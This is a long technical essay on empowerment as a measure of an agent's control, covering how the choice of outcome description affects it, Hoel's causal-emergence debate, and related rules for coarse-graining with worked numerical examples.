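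Reading a noisy sensor repeatedly can also act like a finer resolution. Suppose an agent sets a slider and leaves it there, and a sensor reads the position four times with independent errors. The average of the four readings has half the standard deviation of a single one. When the noise is small, this adds about one bit of empowerment.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) combines these choices in one calculation. It assumes that actions are small enough for their effects to be linear, and allows action and state sequences of any length, with any time step and horizon. The result is a single Gaussian channel with many dimensions. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), varying the lengths of the two sequences and the gap between them reproduces several existing descriptions of control. Papers that use the word "empowerment" may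 therefore measure different things. The choice can vary even within one paper. Zhao and colleagues define the outcome as a sequence of observations, but their algorithm predicts only the final state.

Empowerment measured at a fixed horizon leaves out everything after it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* measures the state at a random time. At each step the process continues with probability γ, the discount factor, so the measurement comes after γ/(1 − γ) steps on average. This is one step for γ = 0.5 and 19 steps for γ = 0.95.

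Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and can turn left or right only at the end, so its choice first affects its position after five steps. It then stays where it is. With a fixed horizon, its empowerment is 0 bits for up to four steps and 1 bit for five or more. If the state is instead read at a random time, it shows the choice only if the reading comes after at least five steps, which has probability γ⁵. Empowerment is therefore 0.03 bits for γ = 0.5 and 0.77 bits for γ = 0.95. This removes the sudden jump, but the modeller still has to choose γ, which sets how much the distant future counts.

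The researchers show the effect on a grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a door. With γ = 0.5, empowerment was high both at the door and in the middle of each room. With γ = 0.95, which sets a longer timescale, it was highest around the door because being able to enter either room quickly mattered more.

### A tiny push with a large effect

A coarse sensor can reveal the effect of a tiny action if the world amplifies that effect. The doubling map is a standard example. The state x is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left.

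At the start, the agent can add either 0 or 2⁻²⁰, which is about one millionth. Adding 2⁻²⁰ flips the 20th binary digit. After 19 steps this digit has moved to first place, where it determines whether x is below ½ or not. A sensor that reads only the first digit can therefore reveal the action:

final reading = original 20th digit XOR action,

where the action is 1 if the agent adds 2⁻²⁰ and 0 if it does not. If the agent knows the starting state exactly, it can choose the final reading and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the 20th digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which, it has 0 bits, like the person who presses a door's button in the dark. Knowing the other 19 leading digits does not help.

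The outcome has only two cells, but to control it the agent must know the starting state to one part in a million. With each additional step of amplification, an action half as large is enough, but the agent must know one more binary digit of the starting state. An empowerment value calculated from the exact starting state therefore describes what an agent with perfect knowledge could control, which can be far more than any real agent could.

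One step later, at step 20, the changed digit drops out. The two possible actions then lead to exactly the same state, and empowerment is 0 bits even for an observer who can read every digit. The saturation argument does not apply because the doubling map is not reversible. For example, it sends both 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.2.

The effect of noise depends on when it enters. Suppose the agent knows the starting state exactly, but the final reading can be off by up to one thousandth. The agent still has the full 1 bit of empowerment unless the final state lies within a thousandth of a point where the first digit changes. If a random disturbance of the same size affects the starting state instead, the 20th digit becomes almost completely unpredictable, and the agent has practically no empowerment. The world amplifies the early disturbance along with the action, but not an error in the final reading.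 A calculation that adds noise only to the final observation can therefore greatly overstate control in a world that amplifies small differences.

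## Can a coarser description show more causal power?

Describing the outcome more coarsely can lower empowerment but never raise it. But since 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues have argued that a coarse description of a system can show stronger causal relationships than a complete one, an effect they call causal emergence. Their measure, like empowerment, is a form of mutual information. It can rise under coarse-graining because it fixes in advance how often each cause is tried, whereas empowerment uses the frequencies that give the highest value.

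### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, first demonstrated the effect in networks of logic gates. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, restated it in terms of communication channels. The system has n possible states, and a table gives the chances of each next state from each current one. Imagine an experimenter who sets the system to every state equally often and records the state one step later. Effective information, or EI, is the mutual information between the state the experimenter sets (C, for cause) and the state that follows (E, for effect):

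EI = H(E) − H(E|C), where each cause has probability 1/n.

Suppose a lamp never lights when its switch is down and lights 80% of the time when the switch is up. With each position used half the time, EI is 0.61 bits. The capacity is 0.62 bits, so equal use is nearly optimal here.

Hoel compares the procedure to a randomised trial, which rules out hidden common causes. Because the procedure tries every state equally often, the result does not depend on how often the system would visit each state if left alone.

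Two features of a system reduce its EI. One is noise, which makes the next state hard to predict. The other is convergence, where different states lead to the same next state. Hoel measures them with two coefficients between 0 and 1:

determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single certain successor. Degeneracy is 0 if all next states are equally common over the whole set of trials, and 1 if every state leads to the same one. Subtracting degeneracy from determinism gives what Hoel calls effectiveness, and

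EI = log₂ n × effectiveness.

The factor log₂ n gives systems with more states a higher EI at the same effectiveness. A reliable two-position switch and a reliable dial with 256 brightness levels both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has 1 bit of EI and the dial has 8. Grouping states always reduces log₂ n. Causal emergence occurs when grouping raises effectiveness enough to outweigh that reduction.

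### Four states and six gates

One of Hoel's examples has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability ⅓ each. If it is in state 4, it stays there. When the experimenter starts the system in each state equally often, the four next states are equally common, so H(E) is 2 bits. Three quarters of the trials leave log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state and the rest leave none, so H(E|C) is 1.19 bits. EI is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

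We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into cell A and let state 4 form cell B. To set the system to A, the experimenter picks one of its three microstates at random. Each cell always leads to itself, so if the experimenter sets each one half the time, EI is 1 bit. The grouping lowers log₂ n from 2 to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1.

The gap widens as the scattering group grows. With one fixed state, EI at the fine level is 0.54 bits for seven scattering states and about 0.01 bits for 999. The grouped value is 1 bit in both cases.

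The effect can also occur without noise. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six AND gates, each of which switches on if both of its inputs were on at the previous step. Its EI is 2.43 bits at the fine level and 3 bits after grouping. One wiring that gives these values connects three pairs of gates in a ring, with each gate taking its inputs from the two gates in the previous pair. Both gates in a pair switch on if both gates in the previous pair were on, and otherwise both switch off.

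A pair has four possible states, and only one of them turns the next pair on. If the experimenter uses all four states equally often, each next pair is on a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits per pair and 2.43 bits for three pairs. The coarse description calls a pair "on" if both gates are on and "off" otherwise. If the experimenter sets each pair "on" half the time, each next pair gives 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits.

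### The capacity was there already

In the four-state system, an experimenter using the fine description could choose state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The next state would then show whether the experimenter had chosen state 4, which conveys 1 bit. No other choice of probabilities can convey more, because states 1, 2 and 3 have identical effects. The fine-level capacity is therefore 1 bit, the same as EI after grouping.

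The network of gates gives the same result. It can reach eight next states, since each of the three pairs ends up on or off. The network is deterministic, so its fine-level capacity is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

In both systems, grouping changed how often the experimenter tried each microstate, because the experimenter used each cell equally often and the cells differed in size. The share of trials that used state 4 rose from a quarter to half, and so did the share for the one state of each pair that turns the next pair on.

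The capacity limits every such gain. Let U be the cell the experimenter chooses, X the microstate picked within it, Y the next microstate and V the cell that contains Y. Choosing a cell is a bundled way of choosing a microstate, and V is a coarser report of Y. By the data-processing inequality,

coarse-level EI = I(U;V) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ fine-level capacity.

Grouping can therefore raise EI only if using the microstates equally achieves less than the channel capacity. Hoel points out that causal emergence cannot occur in systems with enough symmetry, because equal use is already optimal for them. He also defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any permitted description can reach, and acknowledges that it cannot exceed the channel capacity.

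The two capacities can differ because a description allows only certain mixtures. In another of Hoel's examples, six of eight states lead to all eight with equal probability, and each of the other two always leads to itself. EI is 0.63 bits with all eight states, and 1 bit if the description leaves out the six noisy ones. Grouping the six into one cell and keeping the other two separate would give 1.21 bits. Reaching the channel capacity of 1.25 bits requires using the noisy cell 21% of the time, but the three-cell description uses it a third of the time because it weights its cells equally.

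Hoel also groups states whose effects differ. In a version of the system with seven scattering states, each of the seven has its own pattern of next states, and none of them leads to the eighth. EI is 0.81 bits at the fine level and 1 bit when the seven are grouped together. But an experimenter who chose the eighth state 45% of the time and divided the remaining trials equally among the seven would convey about 1.16 bits at the fine level. The coarse description has a higher EI even though it discards information that an experimenter could convey by choosing the states in better proportions.

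| System | Fine-level EI | Coarse-level EI | Fine-level capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scattering states, one fixed | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Seven identical scattering states, one fixed | 0.54 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Seven different scattering states, one fixed | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | at least 1.15 bits |
| Six fully noisy states, two fixed | 0.63 bits | 1 bit with the noisy states left out | 1.25 bits |
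| Six AND gates | 2.43 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

### A dimmer and a switch

Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, found the same effect in a system with continuous states. In their example, a person uses a dimmer to set a lamp's brightness, with random errors in both the dimmer setting and the recorded brightness. They compared this dimmer with a switch that uses only the two ends of the dimmer's range. The dimmer has more EI when the errors are small, because the person can produce many distinguishable levels of brightness, but the switch has more when the errors are large enough.

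Suppose a dial has four positions. The lowest always leaves the lamp off, the highest always turns it on, and each of the two in between turns it on half the time. Using all four equally often conveys 0.5 bits, while using only the two ends equally often conveys 1 bit. The dial's capacity is also 1 bit, because a person can skip the middle positions. For the same reason, the dimmer's capacity can never be lower than the switch's.

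Chvykov and Hoel themselves attribute the effect to averaging over all the interventions. They draw the practical lesson that a useful device isolates the most powerful controls. This is good advice for designing a lamp whose users will try every position, but it does not mean that removing positions gives a skilled user more control.

### The dispute over equal use

The computer scientist Aaronson called the gain a "normalization issue" in his 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. His example has seven states that all lead to state 1 and an eighth that stays where it is. The coarse description groups the first seven into one cell and leaves the eighth in its own. Hoel's method uses the eight microstates equally often at the fine level but the two cells equally often at the coarse level, so it compares the results of different experiments. If the microstates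 are used equally often at both levels, the larger cell gets seven eighths of the trials, and both descriptions give 0.54 bits. If the cells are used equally often at both levels, both descriptions give 1 bit. For any distribution used at both levels, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the coarse description cannot convey more information than the fine one.

Aaronson accepted that people need higher-level explanations. He had earlier said that Hoel's essay *Agent Above, Atom Below* contained little with which "the world's most orthodox reductionist would disagree". A question about poor airline service calls for an answer about economics or politics, even if the airline is made entirely of particles. He objected to the further claim that the coarse level has causal power that the fine level lacks.

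Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence* (2021), replied that each level should be tested by trying its own states equally often. To test whether a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter flips it up half the time and down half the time. If the trials had to use every microstate equally often instead, the experimenter would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each. The measured strength of the switch would then depend on those numbers, which have nothing to do with switching lights. Hoel also argued against carrying the coarse distribution down to the microstates, because this treats the fine level as though it were already coarse.

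The light-switch argument is a good reason not to weight atomic arrangements equally when studying a switch. But it applies equally to the fine-level EI in Hoel's comparison. That value falls from 0.81 to 0.01 bits when the scattering group grows from three states to 999, even though an experimenter can still produce the same two distinguishable results. A comparison between levels that uses this value therefore also depends on the number of microstates.

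Using microstates unequally also doesn't turn a fine description into a coarse one. In the four-state system, the best mixture can use all four microstates, and the record still distinguishes all four outcomes, though their frequencies have changed. Hoel's reply is stronger when the best mixture never uses some states, because an experimenter who excludes them has in effect adopted a smaller model, although the same experiment was already available at the fine level.

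Hoel also argues from error-correcting codes, which add structure to a message so that it survives noise. Suppose somebody sends twelve binary digits through the four-state system. If each microstate stands for two digits, the message takes six steps, but most attempts to send states 1, 2 or 3 fail. If the cells stand for 0 and 1, the message takes twelve steps and always arrives intact. In *now published my new theory of emergence*, Hoel still presents coarse descriptions as encodings that add error correction to causal relationships.

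The analogy is sound because the grouping in this example lets a sender use the system reliably at its full capacity. But that capacity belongs to the fine-level system, which is the channel here, and the code makes the capacity easier to use without increasing it.

### What a coarse intervention means

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise a separate objection that Hoel's theory allows seriously ambiguous coarse interventions. Total cholesterol, a standard example, combines two kinds of lipoprotein with different effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind has increased. Hoel's method gives a definite answer by averaging equally over the microstates in a cell, but a doctor has no reason to expect a given drug to act in those proportions.

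The seven scattering states have the same ambiguity. Setting the system to their shared cell has a predictable effect at the coarse level, because the system stays in that cell. But predicting which of the seven states comes next still requires knowing how the experimenter chose a state within the cell. Eberhardt and Lee also show that leaving out a variable and then grouping states can give a different model from grouping first.

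Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that coarse descriptions can be more informative in Hoel's sense but denies that this adds causal power. Any intervention on a cell is also an intervention on a microstate, and regrouping the states changes only the description. He therefore reads causal emergence as a claim about explanation and prediction. On this reading, EI helps identify real patterns in the system that a person could use without tracking every detail. The capacity calculation does not refute this claim, because the claim concerns what is useful to someone with limited knowledge or effort.

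Hoel concedes in his primer that nobody has proved EI to be the uniquely correct measure of causation. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) tested more than a dozen measures and found cases of causal emergence with all of them, though EI was the most conservative. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2016) report that integrated information, which measures how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts, can also be higher in a coarser description. They also hide the inner workings of a group of elements and keep only its inputs and outputs, instead of averaging over the group.

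The capacity bound does not refute these results, because it applies to mutual information and many of the measures quantify something different. Agreement among the measures is also weaker evidence than it looks if they depend on the same properties. Comolatti and Hoel attribute the gains to determinism and degeneracy, which affect all the measures, so one would expect the measures to rise together.

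### The revised theory and acceptable groupings

Hoel has since revised the theory in a paper that circulated as *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) and was published as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026). In the published version, he lists the reliance on EI and its uniform distribution among the problems to solve. He now compares descriptions by effectiveness alone, without the factor log₂ n. He still recommends equal use at each level, but says the revised theory does not need it to detect causal emergence.

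His main illustration has eight states in two blocks of four. From any state, the system moves to a random state in the same block. When the states are used equally, EI is 1 bit both at the fine level and after each block becomes a cell, so there is no causal emergence under the original theory. Because the cells are the same size, using the states equally also uses the cells equally. Under the revised theory there is a gain, because effectiveness rises from ⅓ to 1.

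This meets Aaronson's demand for compatible distributions, but it also changes what the comparison measures. The information is 1 bit at both levels, but the revised theory divides it by log₂ 8 = 3 at the fine level and by log₂ 2 = 1 at the coarse level. The coarse description is more efficient because it makes fuller use of a smaller set of states, but it transmits no additional information about the cause.

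Hoel then changes the system step by step until it always stays in whichever of the eight states it is in. Both descriptions now have an effectiveness of 1, so grouping the states no longer increases effectiveness. But the fine description conveys 3 bits and the coarse one conveys 1. Effectiveness does not reflect this loss of 2 bits, just as it does not distinguish a two-position switch from a 256-level dial.

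The revised theory also restricts which coarse-grainings count. Hoel checks whether each one is dynamically consistent, meaning that its averaged rules agree with how the underlying states move, and discards those that fail. This guards against errors in averaged macro-models. He stresses that consistency is not enough for causal emergence, since a consistent description may not increase effectiveness.

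In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) apply the revised measure to every possible grouping of a system's states instead of one sequence of increasingly coarse groupings. A system with eight states has 4,140 groupings, and the researchers call most of them "junk" because they produce noisy, confusing rules. They credit a grouping only with the amount by which its effectiveness exceeds that of every finer description below it. In one five-state system, five of the 52 groupings show such a gain. The largest gain comes from the grouping that separates a source state, two states that form a cycle, and two states that the system never leaves.

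Another of their systems shows how the revised measure can favour a description that conveys less. It has six states, and the researchers compare two ways of forming three cells. Multiplying effectiveness by log₂ n converts their results back into bits:

| Description | Effectiveness | EI |
|---|---|---|
| All six states | 0.63 | 1.63 bits |
| Three cells, well-chosen pairs | 0.84 | 1.33 bits |
| Three cells, a generic grouping | 0.13 | 0.21 bits |

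The well-chosen pairs count as causally emergent under the revised theory even though grouping loses 0.3 bits. Comparing the two groupings still distinguishes a description that preserves most of the system's causal structure from one that destroys it.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, propose a more general test with three conditions. The coarse-graining must belong to a class the researcher has declared acceptable, it must do more than rename the states, and it must improve a stated property. They note that consistency alone would admit the grouping that puts everything into one cell. They also say that the verdict depends on the observer, who chooses the property and the acceptable class. Finding the best coarse-graining for a property reduces this freedom, but someone must still choose the property first.

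### From effective information to empowerment

Empowerment is already the maximum over all mixtures of actions, so grouping actions cannot increase it. Suppose the agent has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. When every option is used equally often, bundling those 99 into one option raises the information conveyed from about 0.08 bits to 1 bit. Measured by effective information, this is a large case of causal emergence, but the agent's empowerment is 1 bit with or without the bundling.

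The gain can still matter to an agent that does not find the best mixture of options. A learning program that tries its options at random will discover both outcomes much sooner with two options than with 100. Having fewer options raises its effective empowerment, which is calculated from the way it actually chooses. Hoel's work on codes is therefore relevant to designing an agent's options and to any estimate that assumes equal use, but it gives no reason to expect the maximum empowerment to rise.

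Effective information also assumes an experimenter who can set the entire system to any state, whereas an agent controls only its actions and starts from the current state. In the ring of AND gates, suppose an agent controls a single gate and reads the whole network one step later. If the other gate in its pair is on, the agent decides whether the next pair switches on, and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the other gate is off, the agent's gate has no effect on the next state, and the agent has 0 bits. The network's EI is the same in both situations (2.43 or 3 bits, depending on the description), so it can't be used to tell which is better for the agent.

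Dividing empowerment by the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes would give a score that, like Hoel's effectiveness, can rise under coarse-graining. For the two-button screen with two pixels of static, the score would be ⅓ with the static in the description and 1 without it, so it would favour leaving out detail that the agent cannot affect. But in the room with six microstates, where the person can bring about every combination of door and dust, the full description, the door-only description and the dust-only description would all score 1, so the score would give no reason to prefer the door-only description.

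The search procedures do not carry over either. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that users of Hoel's original theory must fix a coarse-graining beforehand or search for the one with the highest EI. That search can return a description coarser than the original. A search for the highest empowerment never has a reason to, because no coarser report of the same outcome can have higher empowerment than the finest one. If the agent can move the dust, a modeller therefore needs some reason other than maximising empowerment to ignore it.

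## Letting the agent's sensors or the world's dynamics fix the description

A modeller could justify ignoring the dust if the agent cannot perceive it or if it does not affect anything that happens later. Several rules for choosing a description start from facts like these and need no list of goals. If one of them worked in general, a modeller could calculate empowerment without first deciding what matters.

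### What the agent can perceive

The oldest rule treats the agent's own sensor readings as the outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as how much information the agent can imprint on its environment and then recapture through its sensors. The practical argument for this rule is that people can't learn to use a control if they never notice its effects.

In the room, the person has 1 bit of empowerment if they can see only the door, and 2.58 bits if they can also see the dust. The rule also ranks the person locked in with the dust below the one who can use the door and window, as long as they cannot see the dust.

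This raises the question of which sensors an agent should have. Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to choose them. Their agent was on an infinite grid around the source of a marker substance, whose concentration fell with distance. It had detectors at fixed positions relative to its body, and its reading was which detector registered the highest concentration. That is the detector nearest the source, so each layout groups the agent's possible positions into cells, and the program was in effect searching for a coarse-graining. It scored each layout by its four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty for each detector.

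The best detector layout depended on where the agent started. At the source, the detectors spread around the agent and their exact positions mattered little. Seven or more squares away, a cluster formed roughly where the source was. Farther out still, a one-dimensional arrangement replaced the cluster and registered the source's direction instead of its location. The researchers had not told the program to look for either feature. When they let the agent's actuators evolve instead, many arrangements did equally well. The researchers suggest that an agent can adapt its action sequences to almost any actuators, but has to take the world's information in the form it arrives in.

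The experiment shows that selection for empowerment can find sensors suited to a place, but the result depends partly on the penalty for sensors. An agent can reach 41 squares in four steps, so no layout can give more than log₂ 41 ≈ 5.36 bits, and without a penalty no layout could beat one that distinguished all 41. In the room, a dust sensor adds 1.58 bits and a door sensor adds 1 bit. With a penalty of 1.2 bits per sensor, this kind of selection would keep the dust sensor and remove the door sensor.

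Natural selection favors survival and reproduction instead of bits. Fish that live in permanent darkness have little use for good eyes, and their descendants tend to lose them. An animal's senses therefore reflect what helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. Salge and colleagues argue that an animal that sought empowerment through such senses would head for the conditions in which it evolved. This is a good reason to let an animal's senses set the description, but it depends on a goal, reproduction, having already shaped those senses, so it doesn't extend to a camera attached to a robot.

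Sensors can also determine what an agent seeks. Capdepuy and colleagues evolved groups of agents that could sense only how many others lay in each direction. Agents had nothing to perceive in empty space and could not move in a dense crowd. The groups evolved for high empowerment formed structures that gave agents both others to sense and room to move. If their sensors had detected something else, the agents would not have had this reason to gather.

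### Bodies, pendulums and flocks

Salge and colleagues varied the agent's body in their block-world experiments. They put three agents in identical worlds, 3 × 3 blocks across and 8 high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. One agent could climb a step one block high, one could not climb, and one could fly. Each estimated the empowerment of a state by simulating 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counting the different locations where they ended.

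After 1,000 turns, the climbing agent had usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases. The flying agent had cleared away the blocks in the middle, which were only obstacles to it. The agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could never have got out of a hole. The researchers also calculated what each world would offer an agent with a different body, and found that the climber's and flyer's worlds each suited the kind of agent that had shaped it better than the other kind.

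In another world, a stream of lava separated the climbing agent from most of the ground and killed any agent next to it. The agent usually laid a block of earth over the lava and crossed. It avoided the lava without any separate penalty for dying, because death reduces empowerment to zero.

These results show that empowerment changes with an agent's body once the description is fixed. They are not evidence that the agent's senses can supply the description, because the agents knew the full state of their world and the researchers chose to count only locations.

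*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* represents the choice of description as a matrix, C, which selects the parts of an agent's future state that the agent seeks to control. In the first experiment, an elastic tendon connects the tips of two motorised pendulums, and C selects each pendulum's own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to stand upright and hold the weaker one back. With motors of similar strength, both could stand up together. When the right pendulum acted to raise the left one's empowerment instead of its own, the left one could stand up even with some motors that were otherwise too weak to lift it.

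The second experiment uses a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn towards their neighbours' headings. With this tendency alone, the whole flock ends up moving the same way, and each agent loses most of its control over its own heading. When each agent also acts to keep that control, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions.

According to the paper, a different matrix C would probably have produced a different flock. It cites an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner in which each agent maximised the number of distinct views it could reach, and the flock stayed together and moved in one direction. The contrast suggests that the choice of matrix matters, but the models also differ in their actions and in how they calculate the future. Both new experiments use the agent's own angle, and the paper leaves other choices of C to later work. The paper calls C a sensor, but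 C encodes what the agent seeks, which may be much less than it can perceive.

### Blindfolds and screens

One objection to the sensor rule is that dulling a sensor lowers the score even when the agent's effect on the world stays the same. A person who cannot see, hear or feel whether the door has opened has 0 bits of empowerment over it, even if they can open it and let other people out. Defenders can reply that the person has lost something, because they can no longer use the door deliberately. This reply is sound if we want to know what an agent can steer, but not if we want to know what it can do to others, since a factory affects the air just as much when its owners cannot smell the smoke.

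The opposite problem arises when an agent controls little except its own display. Suppose the person locked in the dusty room has a tablet that can show any of 1,000 pictures. They can see every picture, so the tablet alone gives them log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, far more than the 2 bits of the person with a working door and window. Klyubin and colleagues require actions to affect sensors through the environment, but the tablet is part of the environment, so this requirement does not exclude it.

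A modeller can leave out the tablet and count only, say, the readings that show where the person is. But the person's eyes see both the tablet and the door, so the decision to exclude one of them must be based on something other than the person's sensors.

### Merging outcomes that give the same evidence

The dartboard, where merging strips that gave the same evidence about the player's aim lost nothing, suggests a rule that does not depend on anybody's senses. We can merge outcomes y and y′ whenever their probabilities keep a fixed ratio across all actions:

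p(y′ | s, aⁿ) = c · p(y | s, aⁿ), with the same c for every sequence aⁿ.

Bayes' rule shows why this is safe. The probability that the agent chose the sequence aⁿ, given the outcome y′, is

p(aⁿ | y′, s) = c · p(aⁿ) p(y | s, aⁿ) / Σ c · p(aⁿ) p(y | s, aⁿ) = p(aⁿ | y, s),

where the sum runs over all sequences. The constant cancels, so an observer learns the same thing about the agent's actions from either outcome. Merging them preserves the mutual information for every mixture of actions, and therefore preserves the capacity exactly. The order of the mergers makes no difference to the final cells, which statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic.

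This rule is attractive because it leaves the modeller nothing to choose once the fine channel is given. It also handles noise well. On the screen with two pixels of static, the rule merges the four static patterns that accompany a black picture into one cell and the four that accompany a white picture into another, and the agent keeps its 1 bit.

On the faulty screen, where a corner light shows whether the picture has been inverted, the same rule groups screens by which button the agent pressed. A black picture with the light off and a white picture with the light on both mean that the agent pressed the button for black, so they belong in one cell. The other two screens form the second cell. Empowerment is still 1 bit, but each cell contains both a black picture and a white one, so the cell doesn't determine which picture appeared. Someone who wants a black picture gets one only half the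 time, whichever button they press.

The rule merges nothing in the room with six microstates. Each microstate follows from a different movement, so no two have probabilities in a fixed ratio, and the person still has 2.58 bits. The person locked in with the dust still has 3 bits and ranks above the person with the door and window. The rule never changes an empowerment value, so it never changes a ranking and cannot correct a fine description that gives weight to trivial effects. If the fine description gives log₂ K bits everywhere because every action leaves a trace, the merged description also gives log₂ K bits everywhere.

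A modeller could relax the rule to also merge outcomes when doing so loses very little information. Suppose one button turns a pixel on 50% of the time and the other 51%. The pixel carries less than 0.0001 bits about the choice, so a small tolerance would remove it. But the dust in the locked room carries 3 bits, so any tolerance large enough to remove it would also remove a door that carries only 1 bit.

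Limiting the number of cells does not help either. All 31 ways of dividing the room's six microstates into two cells give exactly 1 bit. Separating the open door from the shut one does no better than putting "open, with the dust on the left" in one cell and the other five microstates in the second.

### Cells with self-contained dynamics

Physicists can often leave out detail that their predictions don't need, such as the motion of single molecules when they predict a gas's pressure and temperature. This suggests choosing lumpable cells, which means that the next cell depends only on the present cell and the action, not on which microstate within the present cell the system is in.

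On its own, the requirement is too weak, because the finest description and a single all-inclusive cell both meet it. The method of Shalizi and Moore therefore begins with variables that somebody can observe and wants to predict. The dynamics then determine which distinctions to keep:

1. Record the history of the chosen variables.
2. Put two histories into the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything those variables may do next.
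3. If the present readings do not show which group the system is in, add a variable or a record of the past. If some distinction never changes the predictions, drop it.

The groups, called causal states, form the coarsest description that predicts the chosen variables as well as their whole history does. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields previously applied to it. An observer can either record all those fields or add one variable, the magnet's present magnetisation. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules have indistinguishable ends, so an observer who records their direction as an arrow can treat opposite arrows as the same without losing predictive power.

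Shalizi and Moore describe systems that run by themselves, but one can extend their grouping to agents by requiring the same predictions for every sequence of actions. In the railway station example, this would give each platform its own cell and so correct the averaged model.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, connect self-contained levels with control. They compare such a level to software: when a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the values stored, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing. They call a level causally closed if interventions on its variables are enough to guarantee particular outcomes at that level. To find such levels, they compare the distinctions in a system's microscopic past that affect its large-scale future with those in its large-scale past that affect it. If the microscopic past adds nothing, the level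 is self-contained.

They argue that such levels matter because some interventions are much easier than others. Changing the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water is almost impossible, while warming the whole glass is easy. At a closed, or self-contained, level, an agent can get results without microscopic knowledge and with a reasonable amount of energy. This is a strong reason to prefer closed descriptions when calculating what a real agent could do. But closure does not measure control, because a level can be closed even if the agent has no way to influence it. For example, we cannot steer the planets even though we can predict their orbits from a few large-scale variables.

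The lumpability requirement might not exclude any description of the room. Suppose each of the six movements produces its own microstate, whatever state the room started in. The next microstate then depends only on the movement, so all 203 partitions of the six microstates are lumpable. Depending on the partition, empowerment ranges from 0 to 2.58 bits.

Stronger connections between the door and the dust would shorten the list, but the partitions that remain might leave out what the person controls. Suppose the person can now move only the door. If an open door lets in a draught that blows the dust to the right, the dust's next position depends on the door, so the dust-only partition fails and the door-only partition passes. If instead the dust never moves but jams the door when it lies on the left, the door-only partition fails and the dust-only partition passes. In this second case the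 person has no control over the dust, so the dust-only partition gives them 0 bits.

Shalizi and Moore propose a further criterion, predictive efficiency, which is the fraction of the information in the present state that helps predict the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help predict the energy a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 0.87. For the gas's microstate, with steps of a nanosecond, it is about 0.5. The coarse description scores higher, but the criterion favours variables that persist, and these may be ones that no agent can change. For example, the colour of a wall that nobody can repaint is perfectly predictable but adds nothing to any agent's empowerment.

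The main objection to this approach, which Shalizi and Moore accept, is that the dynamics cannot show what one should predict. Descriptions of a fluid by its local densities and by its overall averages can both be accurate, because people use them to answer different questions. As Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions." Once one has chosen to predict the door, the dynamics can show what else one must track to do so.

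Their method is still useful after that choice. A modeller who cares which town the traveller reaches can use the dynamics to identify the platforms as intermediate states, and still count only towns as outcomes. Including the platforms makes the prediction correct.

### What makes a difference far away

Another way to separate the door from the dust is to ask which of them still matters to things at a distance. Let X be the full outcome of the agent's actions, and let D be some chosen variables far away from it in space or time. We merge two outcomes if they lead to the same probabilities for D:

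f(x) = f(x′) whenever p(D | x) = p(D | x′).

The summary f(X) then contains everything about X that helps predict D. For example, a computer's output depends on whether each transistor is on or off, and rarely on its exact voltage. A star's pull on distant stars depends on its mass and position, not on the details of the gas inside it.

Most detail is lost before it reaches distant variables because its effects mix with those of many other variables. Suppose an action sets a switch to 0 or 1, and the distant variable is the XOR of that switch and k others. An observer knows the position of each of the other switches with 99% certainty. With one other switch, the action conveys 0.92 bits. With ten, it conveys 0.56 bits. With a hundred, it conveys only 0.01 bits, because the small uncertainties combine to make the distant variable almost impossible to predict from the action.

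The rule is attractive because it picks out things that many goals require without assuming any particular goal. In a strategy game on a finite map, a player can eventually move their units anywhere and can spend resources to replace buildings. The player's options much later therefore depend mainly on their resources, so players with quite different plans fight over the same resources. More generally, any goal that concerns only D depends on X only through f(X). Agents with different goals of this kind will compete to control the same summary, f(X), and have no reason to compete for the details it omits.

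Suppose D is who can be in the corridor outside the room an hour from now. The door's position affects D, but the dust has no noticeable effect on it. The person in the dusty room can arrange the dust but cannot open the door, so they have 0 bits. The person who can open the door has 1 bit, and their window adds nothing if it does not affect the corridor. Most people would expect this ranking.

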